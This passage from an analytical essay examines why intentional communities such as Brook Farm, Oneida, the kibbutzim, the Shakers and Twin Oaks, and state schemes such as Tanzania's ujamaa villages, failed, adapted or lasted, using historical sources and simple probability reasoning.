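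Open admission is the best-supported cause, because nobody disputes that it happened and it helps to explain several of the others. Strangers had to agree on how to live, and the offer appealed most to those with the least to contribute. Each new constitution then reopened the question of who would control Owen's land. The site and buildings were good enough, since up to a thousand members of the Harmony Society had prospered there for ten years, though malaria was one of their reasons for leaving. But the Society selected its members, who also shared a faith, a language and a leader, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these Owen needed most.

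### Brook Farm

George Ripley and his friends founded Brook Farm near Boston in 1841. According to Virginia Commonwealth University, Ripley mainly wanted to end the division between educated people and labourers. Members chose their own work. Farming was the main industry, although few members had much farming experience. The community later had about 115 members on 200 acres. They enjoyed plays, picnics and dancing, and their school attracted paying pupils.

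The school did well but couldn't cover the farm's losses. The members still put up four more buildings, which brought their debt to almost $15,000, according to the Dictionary of Unitarian and Universalist Biography's *Brook Farm*. In 1844 they adopted a version of Fourier's plan, partly because they hoped it would solve their money problems. EBSCO's *Brook Farm* notes that many founding members resigned that year. Parents then took their children out of the school for fear of smallpox, and the school had been the community's most reliable source of income.

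Fourier's plan called for one great building to house everybody. In the summer of 1844, Brook Farm started on a wooden one, three storeys high and 175 feet long, with a dining hall for more than 300 people. In March 1846 a spark from a stovepipe probably set fire to the woodwork, and the building burned down. The members had spent about $7,000 on it and needed $3,000 more to finish it. They had not insured it because nobody lived there yet. The community broke up in 1847, with debts of $17,445 according to the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth.

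The fire was probably not the main cause of the community's end. It left no family homeless, and a solvent community might have recovered from the loss of an empty building. Most of the final debt seems to date from before work on the great building began, if the two sources count debts in the same way. Mass Moments, a Massachusetts history site, puts more weight on the cost of the building itself. Either way, the troubles were linked, except for the smallpox and the fire itself, which were bad luck. Weak farming led to debt, debt encouraged the members to try a new plan, and the plan tied up money in one uninsured building.

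Brook Farm is also the clearest exception to Noyes's theory of depravity, since he found no reports of quarrelling there. His evidence came largely from the community's own newspaper, and the community had an obvious reason to reassure its supporters. But even if the members got on as well as they said, that did not solve their financial problems.

Albert Brisbane, who had brought Fourier's ideas to America, wrote to Noyes that none of these communities had really tested the theory, because none had met any of Fourier's conditions. A fair trial, he wrote, would need "vast resources", able organisers and several years of preparation before anyone moved in. This may be a fair defence of Fourier, but it should worry anyone founding a community on his plan, because a plan that works only if all its conditions are met is conjunctive.

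### Oneida

Noyes's own community lasted more than thirty years. He and his followers settled at Oneida in 1848, after he fled adultery charges in Vermont. *Free Love in Utopia* (Foster, 2002) reports that membership grew from 87 in January 1849 to 205 two years later, and the Social Welfare History Project's *The Oneida Community* gives a figure of 306 by 1878. Members held all property in common. Under "complex marriage", each adult counted as married to all adults of the opposite sex, and the community opposed exclusive couples. Small groups told members about their faults in sessions of "mutual criticism". Above all, members had to accept that God had chosen Noyes to lead them.

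By 1857, Oneida had lost about $40,000 of the roughly $108,000 in property its members had brought in. It then began to prosper by making steel animal traps, and earned about $181,000 over the next ten years. It later added silk thread and canned fruit, and came to depend on hired workers. *The Oneida Community and the utility of liberal capitalism* (Coffee, 2019) found that Oneida's "silk girls" earned an average of $3.14 for a week of 60 to 70 hours.

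A long depression followed the banking crash of 1873, and in 1877 Oneida lost more than $32,000. That year it ran out of money for a new house and stopped work on it, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Oneida Community Timeline*. Noyes meanwhile tried to make his son Theodore the next leader, but Theodore was less devout and more monogamous than his father had thought, according to the Museum of Old Newbury's *Silverware, Sex, and Stirpicults* (2023). A Presbyterian minister was also campaigning against the community's sexual practices. In June 1879 Noyes fled to Canada. Two months later he advised his followers to give up complex marriage, and they did so on 28 August.

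In July 1880 Oneida's managers reported that the community had no effective government and no religious unity. Its businesses owed banks about $60,000, and its divisions threatened its credit. Many members no longer worked hard because others controlled the profits, people had become less thrifty, and the young did as they liked. These problems closely resembled the complaints that Noyes had collected from the followers of Owen and Fourier, whose troubles he had blamed on a lack of religion. On 1 January 1881 the community became a joint-stock company owned by its former members.

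Historians have usually explained Oneida's end by a loss of faith in Noyes, the strains of complex marriage or the scientific ideas that young members brought back from college. Coffee gives more weight to the economy, arguing that hard times damaged Oneida's religion as well as its finances because its leaders had taught that profit was a sign of God's favour. This link is persuasive, but poor earnings were not enough to end the community. It survived 1858, when it made less than $1,800, and in 1879 it reported a profit of about $40,000, although that figure left out interest, taxes and maintenance.

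Public hostility alone did not end Oneida either. During an earlier press campaign, the community suspended complex marriage in March 1852 and resumed it in August, once members had recommitted to Noyes's leadership. By 1879 Noyes was old and would soon leave, his son was not an acceptable successor, the businesses were in debt, and many of the young had stopped believing. Oneida had survived several of these troubles when they came separately. Its end therefore looks more conjunctive than its success does, though one community's history can't show which combination of troubles was necessary.

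Accounts of the last months also differ in tone. Noyes's sister Harriet Skinner counted seven factions, but an undated note in *Life of John Humphrey Noyes* (2003), a collection of documents compiled by the founder's nephew George Wallingford Noyes, praises the "harmonious way" in which members discussed how to dissolve.

### Missing agreements and a misleading figure

Diana Leafe Christian, who edited *Communities* magazine for many years and advises communities, thinks people too often blame conflict on personalities. In *On "Structural Conflict"*, an interview with Henry, she uses *structural conflict* to mean conflict that arises because a group lacks certain basic arrangements. For example, if nobody has written down what happens to a member's money when she leaves, even reasonable people are likely to quarrel over it.

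According to the Foundation for Intentional Community's summary, Christian thinks successful communities share a purpose, make decisions fairly, choose new members by known criteria, communicate well, balance practical with intuitive thinking, and write down clear agreements and hold people to them. New Harmony lacked criteria for members, but it had plenty of written constitutions. Macdonald judged that the Coxsackie community in New York had made many bad laws and had too many people making laws instead of working. Written rules help only if people accept them and the rules leave somebody able to act.

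At Earthaven, the North Carolina ecovillage where Christian has lived, a clear rule caused conflict by requiring everyone's consent for any decision. In the Foundation for Intentional Community's *Village-Building Stumbles*, a member recalls that when some young farmers proposed to clear more land, a group that opposed farming and forest clearing could block them, and each meeting went worse than the last. Ludwig and Rubin, in *Cultural Context and Conflict in Intentional Communities*, surveyed communities and found that members were more satisfied in those with a formal process for resolving conflicts. That supports Christian's view, but the cause could run the other way, since people who already get on well may find it easier to agree on a process.

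Christian is also the source of the often repeated claim that 90% of intentional communities fail. She wrote that "probably 90 percent" of aspiring groups "never get off the ground", as quoted in Life Itself's *Notes on Creating a Life Together by Diana Leafe Christian*. They can't find land, run short of money or get stuck in conflict before they build anything. But the notes' heading for this passage is that 90% of intentional communities fail, and the blog How to Save the World refers to the 90% "that have failed".

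These are very different claims. If 100 groups hope to start a community and ten succeed, 90% have failed in Christian's sense. If those ten last as well as the American communes of the late 1990s did, seven or eight will still be running five years later. Her figure is also only an estimate from experience, and it would be very hard to check because nobody keeps a register of groups that met a few times and gave up.

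### Auroville in 2026

The current dispute at Auroville, in southern India, is about who has the authority to make decisions. Its founders planned it in the 1960s as a town where people of all countries could live in harmony, without money or religious strife. A 1988 act of the Indian parliament gave it an assembly of residents but also a governing board that the national government appoints. The town largely governed itself for decades, according to The Straits Times' *Beloved spiritual utopia under threat in Modi’s India* (2026), but the government now wants to develop it as a tourist destination.

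Some foreign residents of Auroville allege harassment, frozen visas and the destruction of green areas (Expreso, *Auroville en peligro*, 2026). On 6 June 2026 a group of residents held a photo exhibition in Chennai about their complaints over ecology and self-government. The administration says it is only carrying out the founders' vision and a master plan that the government approved in 2001 (Kumar and Prasanna, *Auroville residents voice concern over self-governance and ecology*, 2026). Several of Auroville's official working groups also rejected the exhibition, according to the title of The News Minute's *Auroville working groups term photo exhibition on township controversies 'one-sided'* (2026).

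Both sides appeal to the founders, so a shared vision has not prevented the conflict. The accounts are partisan and Auroville still exists, so it is too early to call this a failure. But the case shows that a community with land, members and a purpose can still lose control of its future because outsiders have legal power over it. This problem hardly appears in Macdonald's notes.

### A few causes that feed one another

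The number of causes depends on how finely we divide them, so a more useful question is whether dealing with one would remove several others.

Suppose five problems could each end a community within ten years, and each has a 20% chance of doing so. If they are independent, a community has about a 33% chance of surviving all five, and eliminating one problem raises that only to 41%. Now suppose half of all communities choose their members badly, and each problem has a 36% chance of ending one of those communities but a 4% chance of ending one of the others. The average risk from each problem is still 20%, but 46% of communities survive all five. If every community chose its members well, 82% would survive.

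The real cases look more like the second example. Problems with money, free-riding, decision-making and succession recur, and each makes the others worse. Debt gives members a reason to leave, which leaves those who remain with more of it to carry. If people can't agree on who decides, they can't deal with someone who won't work. Horace Greeley, a newspaper editor who had promoted Fourier's ideas, complained that new communities attracted "the conceited, the crotchety, the selfish, the headstrong, the pugnacious" along with the noble. A community that admits anyone will therefore tend to have several of these problems at once. Fires, fevers and hostile governments are more independent, but a community with savings and trusted leaders has a better chance of surviving them.

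This is only moderate evidence against the idea that communities fail in endlessly different ways, because nearly all of it comes from people explaining a failure after it happened, often wanting someone to blame. Members more easily remember the man who wouldn't work than the interest rate on the mortgage. Broad labels such as "quarrels" also make different histories look alike, and people who are running out of money will usually quarrel whatever the original problem was. Better evidence would come from asking communities about their troubles every year, before anyone knew which would close.

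### Jonestown and the two kinds of bad outcome

Almost all of these communities ended when people left and somebody sold the land. Members lost savings, and sometimes friends, but went on with their lives. But at Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana run by the American preacher Jim Jones and his Peoples Temple, more than 900 people died on 18 November 1978, about a third of them children. Most died of cyanide, which some drank and others were given by force. Hours earlier, gunmen from the settlement had killed a visiting US congressman, Leo Ryan, and four other people at a nearby airstrip as Ryan tried to leave with members who wanted to go home.

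This required many conditions to hold at once. Nobody in the settlement could overrule Jones. Members had given up their homes and money, and his staff held their passports. The settlement was deep in the jungle, with armed guards and little uncensored news. Jones had rehearsed mass suicide with his followers and obtained the poison. Ryan's visit then convinced him that he was about to lose control. If members had been able to walk to the next town, many more would probably have survived.

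Such conditions are not independent, because a leader who wants complete control has reasons to create most of them himself. Catastrophes should therefore be rare, but more common than if the conditions were independent. In that case, five conditions that each occurred in a tenth of communities would all occur together in only one community in 100,000. None of the 45 communities on Noyes's list is known to have ended in mass death, which is reassuring but would be unsurprising even if the true rate were as high as 5%.

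A community can end in catastrophe without every condition that was present at Jonestown. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves in a rented mansion in a California suburb, without Jonestown's jungle or armed guards. Several combinations of conditions may lead to catastrophe, just as several may lead to a good community. In both groups, members treated their leader's word as beyond question and had cut most of their ties with people outside the group.

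Jonestown used extreme forms of several of Kanter's commitment mechanisms, such as giving up property and loosening ties to outsiders, and these made it harder to escape. Oneida's leader, like Jonestown's, claimed to speak for God, but at least 84 adults left between 1855 and 1880. When he lost his authority over the rest, he went to Canada and they divided the shares. If members can leave easily, more communities will dissolve, but fewer will be able to do their members terrible harm.

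## Can a community give up a founding principle and remain good?

A community in trouble can give up a rule its founders thought essential and carry on, as Oneida did when it became a company. If a good community strictly needs everything its founders thought essential, giving up one such rule should destroy most of its value.

Suppose the members of a village eat together every evening and then vote to close the dining hall. A year later they say they are content. One explanation is *substitution*, where they have lost their neighbours' company but value the extra time with their children just as much. Another is *repair*, where a new weekly supper keeps neighbours in touch as well as the dining hall did. The third is *redefinition*, where they hardly see each other any more and no longer think that neighbours should.

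Substitution counts directly against the strict conjunctive view, because a gain in one good has made up for the loss of another. Repair counts against it less, since a defender can reply that the real condition was company and that the village still meets it. Redefinition doesn't count against it at all, because the members have lowered the standard. They may be right to lower it if the founders asked for the wrong thing, but their contentment can't show that the old standard was too strict.

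To tell these apart, researchers need to ask members the same questions before and after the change, or look at facts that don't depend on members' opinions. Researchers have done both for the Israeli kibbutzim.

### Equal pay as insurance

The first kibbutz, Degania, was founded in 1910, and most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s. Members owned everything jointly, ate in a common dining hall and raised their children in children's houses. They shared income equally, whatever work they did. The economist Ran Abramitzky began studying the kibbutzim in 2000. His colleague David Autor, quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*, calls the kibbutz "almost like a laboratory for learning about incentives".

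Abramitzky argues that equal sharing made sense even for people who cared only about themselves, because it insured them against bad luck. In the early days, malaria could keep half of a kibbutz's workers in bed, and the settlers had no other way to insure their incomes.

An example shows why the founders would agree to share their income, and why the agreement is hard to keep. Suppose each founder has an equal chance of turning out to be someone who can earn 4 or someone who can earn 16. Extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, so let the value of an income be its square root. Without sharing, each founder's prospects are then as good as a certain income of 9. Equal sharing gives each person 10, so they all prefer it. But once they know their abilities, those who can earn 16 would do better to leave. If they all leave, the average income of those who remain falls to 4 and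 nobody is insured.

If members pool only half of what they earn, the high earners end up with 13 and the low earners with 7. Before members know which they will be, this is as good as a guaranteed income of about 9.8, so pooling half provides roughly three-quarters of the insurance benefit of pooling everything. It also halves what a high earner gives up by staying, from 6 to 3. Someone who believes in equal incomes on principle will still regard 13 and 7 as a failure.

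### How the kibbutzim held equal sharing together

Equal sharing gives productive members a reason to leave, less productive outsiders a reason to join, and everyone a reason to work less. The kibbutzim had rules to counter each of these incentives.

Members who left a kibbutz could take very little with them, because they owned no house, had no savings and could expect no inheritance. For many years they could not go to college. In the 1970s they could study subjects that the kibbutz needed, such as agronomy, but not law, which would have been just as useful in a city. Anyone who wanted to join had to live there for a year or two before members voted on whether to accept them. Members used gossip to discourage shirking. A veteran of Degania remembered that nobody would say a word to a man who had shirked, but the atmosphere around him at dinner was enough to make him leave the next morning.

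Abramitzky measured how well this worked by linking people's records in the 1983 and 1995 censuses. Of 1,577 people aged 21 to 54 who lived in a kibbutz in 1983, 343 (22%) had left by 1995. The more educated and skilled were more likely to leave, and this pattern was stronger than among people who moved to cities from other rural areas. Only 90 of 16,789 outsiders had joined a kibbutz, and those 90 had earned about a fifth less than the outsiders who didn't join.

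The evidence on shirking is mixed. In four censuses between 1961 and 1995, kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Israeli Jews. But in a 2005 survey, after many kibbutzim had changed how they paid members, those in kibbutzim with more equal pay thought less of their neighbours' work ethic, even when Abramitzky compared kibbutzim of similar wealth. Perhaps neighbours can easily see whether someone turned up for work but not whether they did it well.

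### The debt crisis

The kibbutzim gave up another founding rule, that children sleep apart from their parents, before they gave up equal pay. Parents increasingly wanted their children to sleep at home, and most kibbutzim agreed in the 1970s and 1980s. Members then needed bigger houses, and many kibbutzim borrowed money to build them.

Borrowing was cheap at first because lenders did not adjust the loans for Israel's very high inflation. If prices double in a year, an unadjusted debt loses half its real value. In 1985 the government brought in a drastic plan to stop inflation. Interest rates rose sharply, loans were linked to prices, and many kibbutzim could not pay what they owed. Falling farm prices made matters worse, and in the 1990s Israel's new technology companies offered skilled members much more than they could earn on the kibbutz.

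So the housing debt from dropping the children's houses contributed to the end of equal pay. This gives the conjunctive view some support, because it shows that the founders' rules depended on one another in ways nobody had planned.

*Economic Crisis and Disillusionment from Socialism* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2025) compares kibbutzim that the crisis hit much harder with those it hit less. Before the crisis, more than 90% of kibbutz votes in national elections went to left-wing parties. Across 149 kibbutzim, the left's vote share in those hit hardest was later about 5 or 6 percentage points lower than it would have been without the crisis, and the effect lasted for over twenty years. Surveys show a similar shift in favour of unequal pay. A debt settlement that most kibbutzim joined from 1997 restored members' trust in their leaders but not their belief in socialism.

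### From equal to unequal pay

In the late 1990s kibbutzim began to replace equal pay with pay based on what members' work would earn elsewhere. Kibbutzim debated the change for about two years on average and needed a very large majority to adopt it. Members then paid a "kibbutz tax", which funded a guaranteed minimum income for the old and the low-paid. *How Responsive Is Investment in Schooling to Changes in Redistributive Policies* (Abramitzky and Lavy, 2014) reports that the tax on an extra shekel of earnings fell from an effective 100% to between 20% and 50%. Thirty-two kibbutzim never made the change. Richer kibbutzim and those in the more socialist of the two main kibbutz movements were more likely to keep equal pay.

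The supplement to Abramitzky and Lavy's paper (2014) gives the monthly pay of 102 working members of one kibbutz, in shekels.

| Education | Members | Pay before the reform | Median pay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 44 | 8,661 | 6,929 |
| College or other further study | 36 | 8,661 | 7,695 |
| Master's degree | 20 | 8,661 | 9,750 |
| Doctorate | 2 | 8,661 | 10,881 |

The typical member without further education lost a fifth of their pay, and even the typical college-educated member lost about a tenth. Mean pay was 8,661 before the reform and, by our calculation from the group averages in the same source, the same afterwards. The reform therefore divided the same total differently in these figures, and we can't use them to judge whether it made this kibbutz richer.

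### What the kibbutzim lost and kept

The most objective evidence of a gain comes from schools. Abramitzky and Lavy compared 74 kibbutzim that reformed between 1998 and 2000 with 33 that reformed in 2003 or 2004. They studied 1,701 students who started tenth grade in 1995 or 1996, before any of these reforms, and 1,648 who started in 1999 or 2000, when only the first group had reformed or was reforming. Among the earlier students, the two groups had similar results. Among the later students, results in the early-reforming kibbutzim had improved relative to the others, both in school completion and in average marks in the national leaving exams. The improvement came mainly from the kibbutzim that had reformed pay the most. In the long run, students from the early-reforming kibbutzim also shifted from attending universities towards attending academic and teachers' colleges.

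About 95% of students in the kibbutzim that reformed early already finished high school, so that figure had little room to rise. The reform may have affected students in several ways. Education now led to better pay, but parents' incomes had also changed, and students no longer had the same reason to study for the good of the kibbutz. Abramitzky and Lavy think the better pay for education mattered most, though they can't fully separate it from the other changes. An economist will count the harder study as a gain, though a founder of the kibbutz might have been sorry that it took higher pay to bring it about.

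The only evidence about work itself is members' opinions. Using surveys from 2001 to 2011, the 2025 study found that members thought much better of their neighbours' work ethic, and of the kibbutz's finances, after a reform. The reform seems to have restored the motivation to work, with pay replacing shared ideals and gossip.

Members' support for "mutual guarantee", the old principle that the community should look after everyone, also rose after the reforms, while their support for equality fell. *Capitalism with Compassion* (2021), an earlier version of the research by Abramitzky, Lavy and colleagues, puts the rise at about 4% on a five-point scale, from a level that was already high. Older members and those with less education, who stood to lose most, moved towards market pay at least as much as the others did.

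But if members redefined their ideals and valued equality less after losing it, their satisfaction with the new system is weaker evidence that they had lost little. Support for market pay began to rise during the debates, before anyone's wages had changed, and the crisis had moved opinion earlier still. Abramitzky and colleagues estimate that a severe crisis made a kibbutz about 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to reform, and that reforming reduced its vote for the left by 4.6 points. Multiplying these estimates suggests that the crisis reduced the left's vote by only 0.7 or 0.8 of a point through reform, between 11% and 16% of its whole effect on voting. They attribute the rest to the crisis directly weakening members' faith in socialism. Votes measure that faith imperfectly, since Israeli parties also disagree about the conflict with the Palestinians.

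The standard did not change completely, though. In the 2021 draft, the reforms had no effect on support for the old principle of taking from each according to ability and giving to each according to need. The surveys can't include people who left because they disliked the new system.

The clearest loss, apart from equality itself, was in how well members got along. In 2005, members of more equal kibbutzim reported a better social atmosphere and better cultural activities than members of less equal ones with similar wealth. This might be because friendlier kibbutzim saw less need to reform. But individual members also described losing trust. One member quoted in the 2025 paper said, "I trust my family, not the kibbutz." A veteran told another interviewer that "they have stolen the kibbutz away from me".

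A government committee then changed the definition of a kibbutz to include "renewed" kibbutzim, which have unequal pay. A member of one of the first kibbutzim to reform agreed, saying, "If people live together and help each other, I think that's a kibbutz!" *The Kibbutz and Israeli Society*, which reconsiders the movement in light of the attacks of 7 October 2023, argues that the kibbutz was mainly a means to national aims rather than an end in itself. On that view, equal pay was never essential, and the kibbutz lost much of its standing when the national emergencies ended, well before most kibbutzim gave up equal pay.

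The number of people in kibbutzim fell from 124,600 in 1990 to 115,300 in 2000, but the 2025 study reports 200,000 members in 265 kibbutzim by 2023. The study also puts them at 2% of Israel's Jewish population, but 200,000 would be nearly 3%, so that figure may include residents who aren't members. Many kibbutzim have built new neighbourhoods for such residents. Israel's population also grew a great deal over those years. These figures don't show that unequal pay brought people back, though it clearly didn't drive everyone away.

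The reformed kibbutzim gave up something essential by their founders' standard, but by the standard of most members who stayed, they kept the most important part, security, and improved much of the rest. This is evidence against the idea that losing one founding principle removes nearly all the value. But the kibbutzim chose which principle to give up after years of argument, and presumably chose one whose loss they thought they could bear. None of them tried giving up free elections or the right to leave. Their experience can therefore show that equal pay was not essential, but it can't show that no principle was.

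### Amana

The Amana Colonies in Iowa gave up more at once. They belonged to a German Protestant movement, the Community of True Inspiration, which settled seven villages there from 1855. Members worked without wages, ate in communal kitchens and worshipped many times a week. The elders ran both the church and the businesses.

By the early 1930s the villages were in serious financial trouble. A fire in 1923 had destroyed the flour mill and badly damaged the woollen mill, and the Depression followed. Some members were doing as little work as they could, and many of the young wanted money and choices of their own. In 1932 the members voted to divide the community into a company and a separate church. The company took over the land and businesses and gave members shares in return for their years of work. Villagers now earned wages, bought their houses and cooked for themselves.

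Amana's members lost the shared meals, the guarantee that everyone would receive the same, and the elders' authority over daily work. They kept their faith, their villages and most of their land, and for many of them private family life took the place of the communal kitchen. Oneida's members had become shareholders after their religion collapsed, but Amana's church survived the change and still holds services, though its membership has shrunk.

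Amana's founders shared property as a way to live together as a church. The movement began in 1714, but its members adopted common property only in the 1840s, after emigrating to America, partly so that poorer members could come too. By that standard, Amana kept its purpose in 1932 and repaired its way of pursuing it. Someone who admired Amana as an example of communism would say that the community ended that year.

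### Hutterites and Shakers

The Hutterites, another German-speaking Protestant group, have kept common property and strict rules about dress, worship and contact with outsiders. They are also the clearest case of a growing communal group. Their North American population grew from about 440 in 1880 to more than 8,500 by 1950, or about 4.3% a year, doubling every 16 or 17 years. They now number roughly 50,000, mostly on the Canadian prairies and in the northern plains of the United States.

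The Hutterites stay communal partly by splitting each colony before its size causes problems. By the time a colony reaches about 120 to 150 people, it has usually been saving for years to buy land and put up buildings for a second one. The families form two groups with a similar mix of ages and skills, and in many colonies they draw lots to decide which group will move. The split keeps each colony small enough for everyone to know everyone else, and it provides enough responsible jobs for the young men.

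By their own standard, the Hutterites have kept nearly everything that matters, because they think giving up one's own will is part of a good life. Most outsiders would say a good deal is missing. Women generally have no vote in a colony's affairs, young people get limited schooling, and anyone who leaves gets no share of the property. The rules are also less fixed than they look. Hutterites use the latest farm machinery, and their families are much smaller now than in the mid-twentieth century, when they averaged about ten children.

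The Hutterites also gave up common property, in the late seventeenth century and again in Russia in 1819, and both times a later generation brought it back. Of those who came to America in the 1870s, only about a third settled in colonies. The others took up private farms, and most of their descendants joined Mennonite churches. A colony Hutterite would say these families lost a central part of the Christian life, but their neighbours saw them as ordinary, devout farmers who were doing fairly well.

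The Shakers show what can happen when a community keeps a rule that makes it hard to replace its members. They shared property, treated the sexes as equal and did not marry or have children. *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes* (Coşgel, 2022) summarises Coşgel's research with the economist John E. Murray on Shaker records. There were 1,373 Shakers in 1800 and 3,842 in 1850, living in 21 communities. By 1920 only 12 communities remained, and today there is one, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine. A death in 2017 left it with two members, and by 2025 newspapers were reporting three, after a woman joined.

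Celibacy made this more likely. If 3,842 people stay for an average of thirty years and have no children, they need about 128 newcomers a year to keep their numbers steady. But the Shakers had also been celibate during the decades when they grew, so something else must have changed. Murray found that recruits to one leading Shaker group increasingly came from large cities, and that these recruits were less likely to stay than country people. Children who grew up among the Shakers were also less likely to stay than adults who had chosen to join. Numbers rose when the economy was bad, but men who joined at those times tended to leave sooner.

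In two other communities, new members were less often able to sign their names than established Shakers or people living nearby. Coşgel thinks this fall in members' skills may have been the main cause of the decline, since equal sharing attracts people with little to contribute. This happened to some extent in the kibbutzim. But Shaker farms and workshops were generally as productive as their neighbours' between 1850 and 1880, when numbers were already falling, so unskilled recruits were probably not ruining them.

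While it lasted, Shaker life seems to have been good in several ways. Although tuberculosis spread easily in their crowded houses, 20-year-old Shakers could expect to live at least ten years longer than people of the same age elsewhere. They also bent some rules. They hired outsiders, and the communities that hired more were less likely to close. After their leaders banned pork in 1841, some western Shakers apparently stopped eating it but kept raising pigs, partly because their hired hands wanted pork.

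The Shakers refused to give up celibacy, and a Shaker would say that a community of married people, however large and happy, would not have been a success. If we judge a community by how long it lasts and how many people it reaches, the Shakers lost most of the success they might have had because of that one rule, but they may have lost nothing if we judge by how well members lived by their own beliefs. The Hutterites show that a communal church can have children and flourish, but their example doesn't show that the Shakers could have become such a church without losing what had drawn people to them.

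### Twin Oaks

Twin Oaks, in rural Virginia, began in 1967 when eight people tried to build the community in Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. The novel's community has about a thousand members, trains them from birth by rewarding good behaviour, and is efficient enough that they work only four hours a day. The founders of Twin Oaks borrowed its system of government, in which a few planners oversee managers for each area of work, and its labour credits, which members earn instead of wages.

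Twin Oaks gave up much of the rest within a few years. Members lost interest in using psychology to shape one another's behaviour. At first an unpopular job earned more credit per hour than a pleasant one, as in the novel, but the community later counted every hour the same. It also built a children's house, named Degania after the first kibbutz, but parents eventually took back most of the work of raising their children, as they did in the kibbutzim.

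Twin Oaks now has around a hundred people, who share their income and have made a living from hammocks, tofu and book indexing. They work about 40 hours a week, far more than Skinner promised, but that includes the cooking, cleaning and childcare that other people do after work.

Compared with the community in the novel, Twin Oaks lost the short working day, the scientific upbringing and any prospect of being a model for the whole country. It kept equality, security and a good deal of freedom to choose one's work. The change to equal credits was a repair, since people still had to do the dull jobs and the new rule was simpler. Giving up behavioural training looks more like substitution, because members accepted a less orderly community in return for more say over their own lives. There was also some redefinition, because people who had set out to redesign society came to be satisfied with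 running a decent place to live.

Los Horcones, a community in Mexico also based on *Walden Two*, kept the behavioural science that Twin Oaks gave up. Its founders started it in 1973 and went on applying the science to their own children. It has stayed much smaller than Twin Oaks but has also lasted for decades. Two cases are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that such a community can last with or without the science.

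Skinner might not have minded that Twin Oaks changed his plan. The founder of the community in his novel cares less about any particular custom than about trying things out and keeping what works. Twin Oaks never measured its results as carefully as Skinner would have wanted, but it did drop the customs its members found they could not live with.

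## What do state plans for an ideal society show?

The members of Twin Oaks could drop a custom they disliked, and anyone who still objected could leave. A government can force people to take part in its plan, so its mistakes can do much more harm. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott asks why so many well-meant state schemes ended badly. His cases include Soviet collective farming, forced resettlement in Tanzania and the building of Brasília.

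### Scott's four conditions

Scott argues that the worst disasters of state planning need four things at once:

- officials who have simplified society enough to record and control it, for instance by giving people permanent surnames and mapping who owns each field
- a belief, which he calls *high modernism*, that experts can use science to redesign the whole of social life
- an authoritarian state that is willing to force the design on people
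- a society too weak to resist, often because of war, revolution or economic collapse

He says all four are "necessary for a full-fledged disaster". He doesn't object to official records as such, since no government could run a welfare system without them. He also thinks high modernism can lead to useful reforms where planners have to negotiate with organised citizens.

On this account, catastrophe is conjunctive, so removing any one of the conditions prevents it. This reverses the usual claim that things can go wrong in many ways but right in only one.

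As at Jonestown, the conditions tend to occur together, because a war or revolution can bring an authoritarian government to power and also weaken everyone who might oppose it. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes a later chapter in which Scott lists only three conditions, because he combines the first two.

Scott's theory covers only catastrophes that come from trying to redesign society. An epidemic or an ethnic massacre can kill huge numbers of people without any such attempt. Each kind of disaster may need several conditions, but there are several kinds, and a country can also fall far short of good without suffering any of them. So Scott gives us reason to doubt that one failure is enough for catastrophe, but not to think that bad outcomes in general are rare.

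### Tanzania's planned villages

When mainland Tanzania became independent in 1961, about eleven in twelve of its rural people lived in scattered homesteads. Julius Nyerere, its first leader, argued that they would have to move into villages to get schools, clinics, clean water and tractors. In 1967 he called for *ujamaa* (roughly "familyhood" in Swahili) villages, where people would also farm together. He insisted at first that nobody should be forced to join.

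Some people had already done this without being told to. In the south-west, young activists began founding communal villages in 1960, and fifteen of these formed the Ruvuma Development Association. Nyerere held one of them up as a model. But when the authorities ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested because they thought it was hard work for no profit. In 1968 the ruling party banned the association and seized its property.

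Few other people moved voluntarily, and Nyerere lost patience. In 1970 he ordered the whole population of Dodoma, a dry central region, into villages within fourteen months. Officials there said that only villagers would get famine relief. In December 1973 he made village living compulsory across the country.

Writers disagree about when force replaced persuasion. *Self-Reliance and the State* (Lal, 2014) gives 1973, as Scott does. African Arguments' *Tanzania* gives 1972, and *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the end of 1969. The dates probably differ because officials began using force years earlier in some regions than in others.

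By Nyerere's own count, about 2 million people lived in the new villages in 1973, 9.1 million in June 1975 and 13 million a few years later. These figures overstate the upheaval, because officials in some regions just relabelled existing settlements, and most people who moved went less than eight kilometres. But African Arguments reports Scott's estimate that the government forced at least five million people to move. Officials burned many homes so the owners couldn't go back.

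The campaign did serious damage to farming. According to Scott, about 60% of the new villages were on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation, so people had to walk a long way to usable plots. They could no longer watch their crops for pests, and crowding often spread cholera and livestock disease. Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food from 1973 to 1975, at a cost that Nyerere said would have bought every family a cow. But resettlement explains only part of the shortage, because the imports began before the national campaign and severe droughts in the mid-1970s also hurt harvests.

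Defenders of ujamaa point to its effect on schooling. In 1967, 7% of the population had completed any public education, and by the 1978 census enrolment was almost 90%, but these figures aren't comparable because the first includes adults who grew up when there were few schools. Better evidence comes from a 2012 thesis by Philip Osafo-Kwaako, one of Carlitz's co-authors, which found that living in a former ujamaa area meant more schooling and better public services but lower consumption. But more schooling doesn't necessarily mean more learning. *What is the Point of Schooling* (2023) finds that elections in Tanzania reward politicians for expanding access to school, even at the expense of quality.

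Carlitz and her colleagues looked for effects on national identity. Schools in the ujamaa period taught children to put the nation before their ethnic group. The researchers compared people who were of primary-school age at the time with people slightly too old or too young, and checked whether the gap between the two groups was wider in districts where more of the rural population had lived in planned villages.

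They found that about two decades after the policy ended, people who had been of school age during it identified more strongly as Tanzanian, and the men among them were more likely to have married outside their ethnic group. They were also more willing to accept one-party rule and less likely to demand that the government answer to voters. Their trust in other ethnic groups had hardly changed. Someone who wants a united country will count much of this as a success. But the schools aimed to change what children wanted from their government, so the pupils' later respect for the state is weak evidence that the state had served them well.

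In Tanzania, schooling improved while farming and freedom suffered, which doesn't fit a model in which one serious flaw removes nearly all the value. This record fits Scott's theory better if his conditions are matters of degree. Ethiopia's revolutionary government was more ruthless. It claimed to have moved 4.6 million people by March 1986, about a year into its campaign, and its brutality helped to provoke the rebellions that overthrew it. Scott thinks the Tanzanian campaign did less harm partly because the state was weaker and farmers could run away, smuggle their crops or work as slowly as they dared.

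### Brasília

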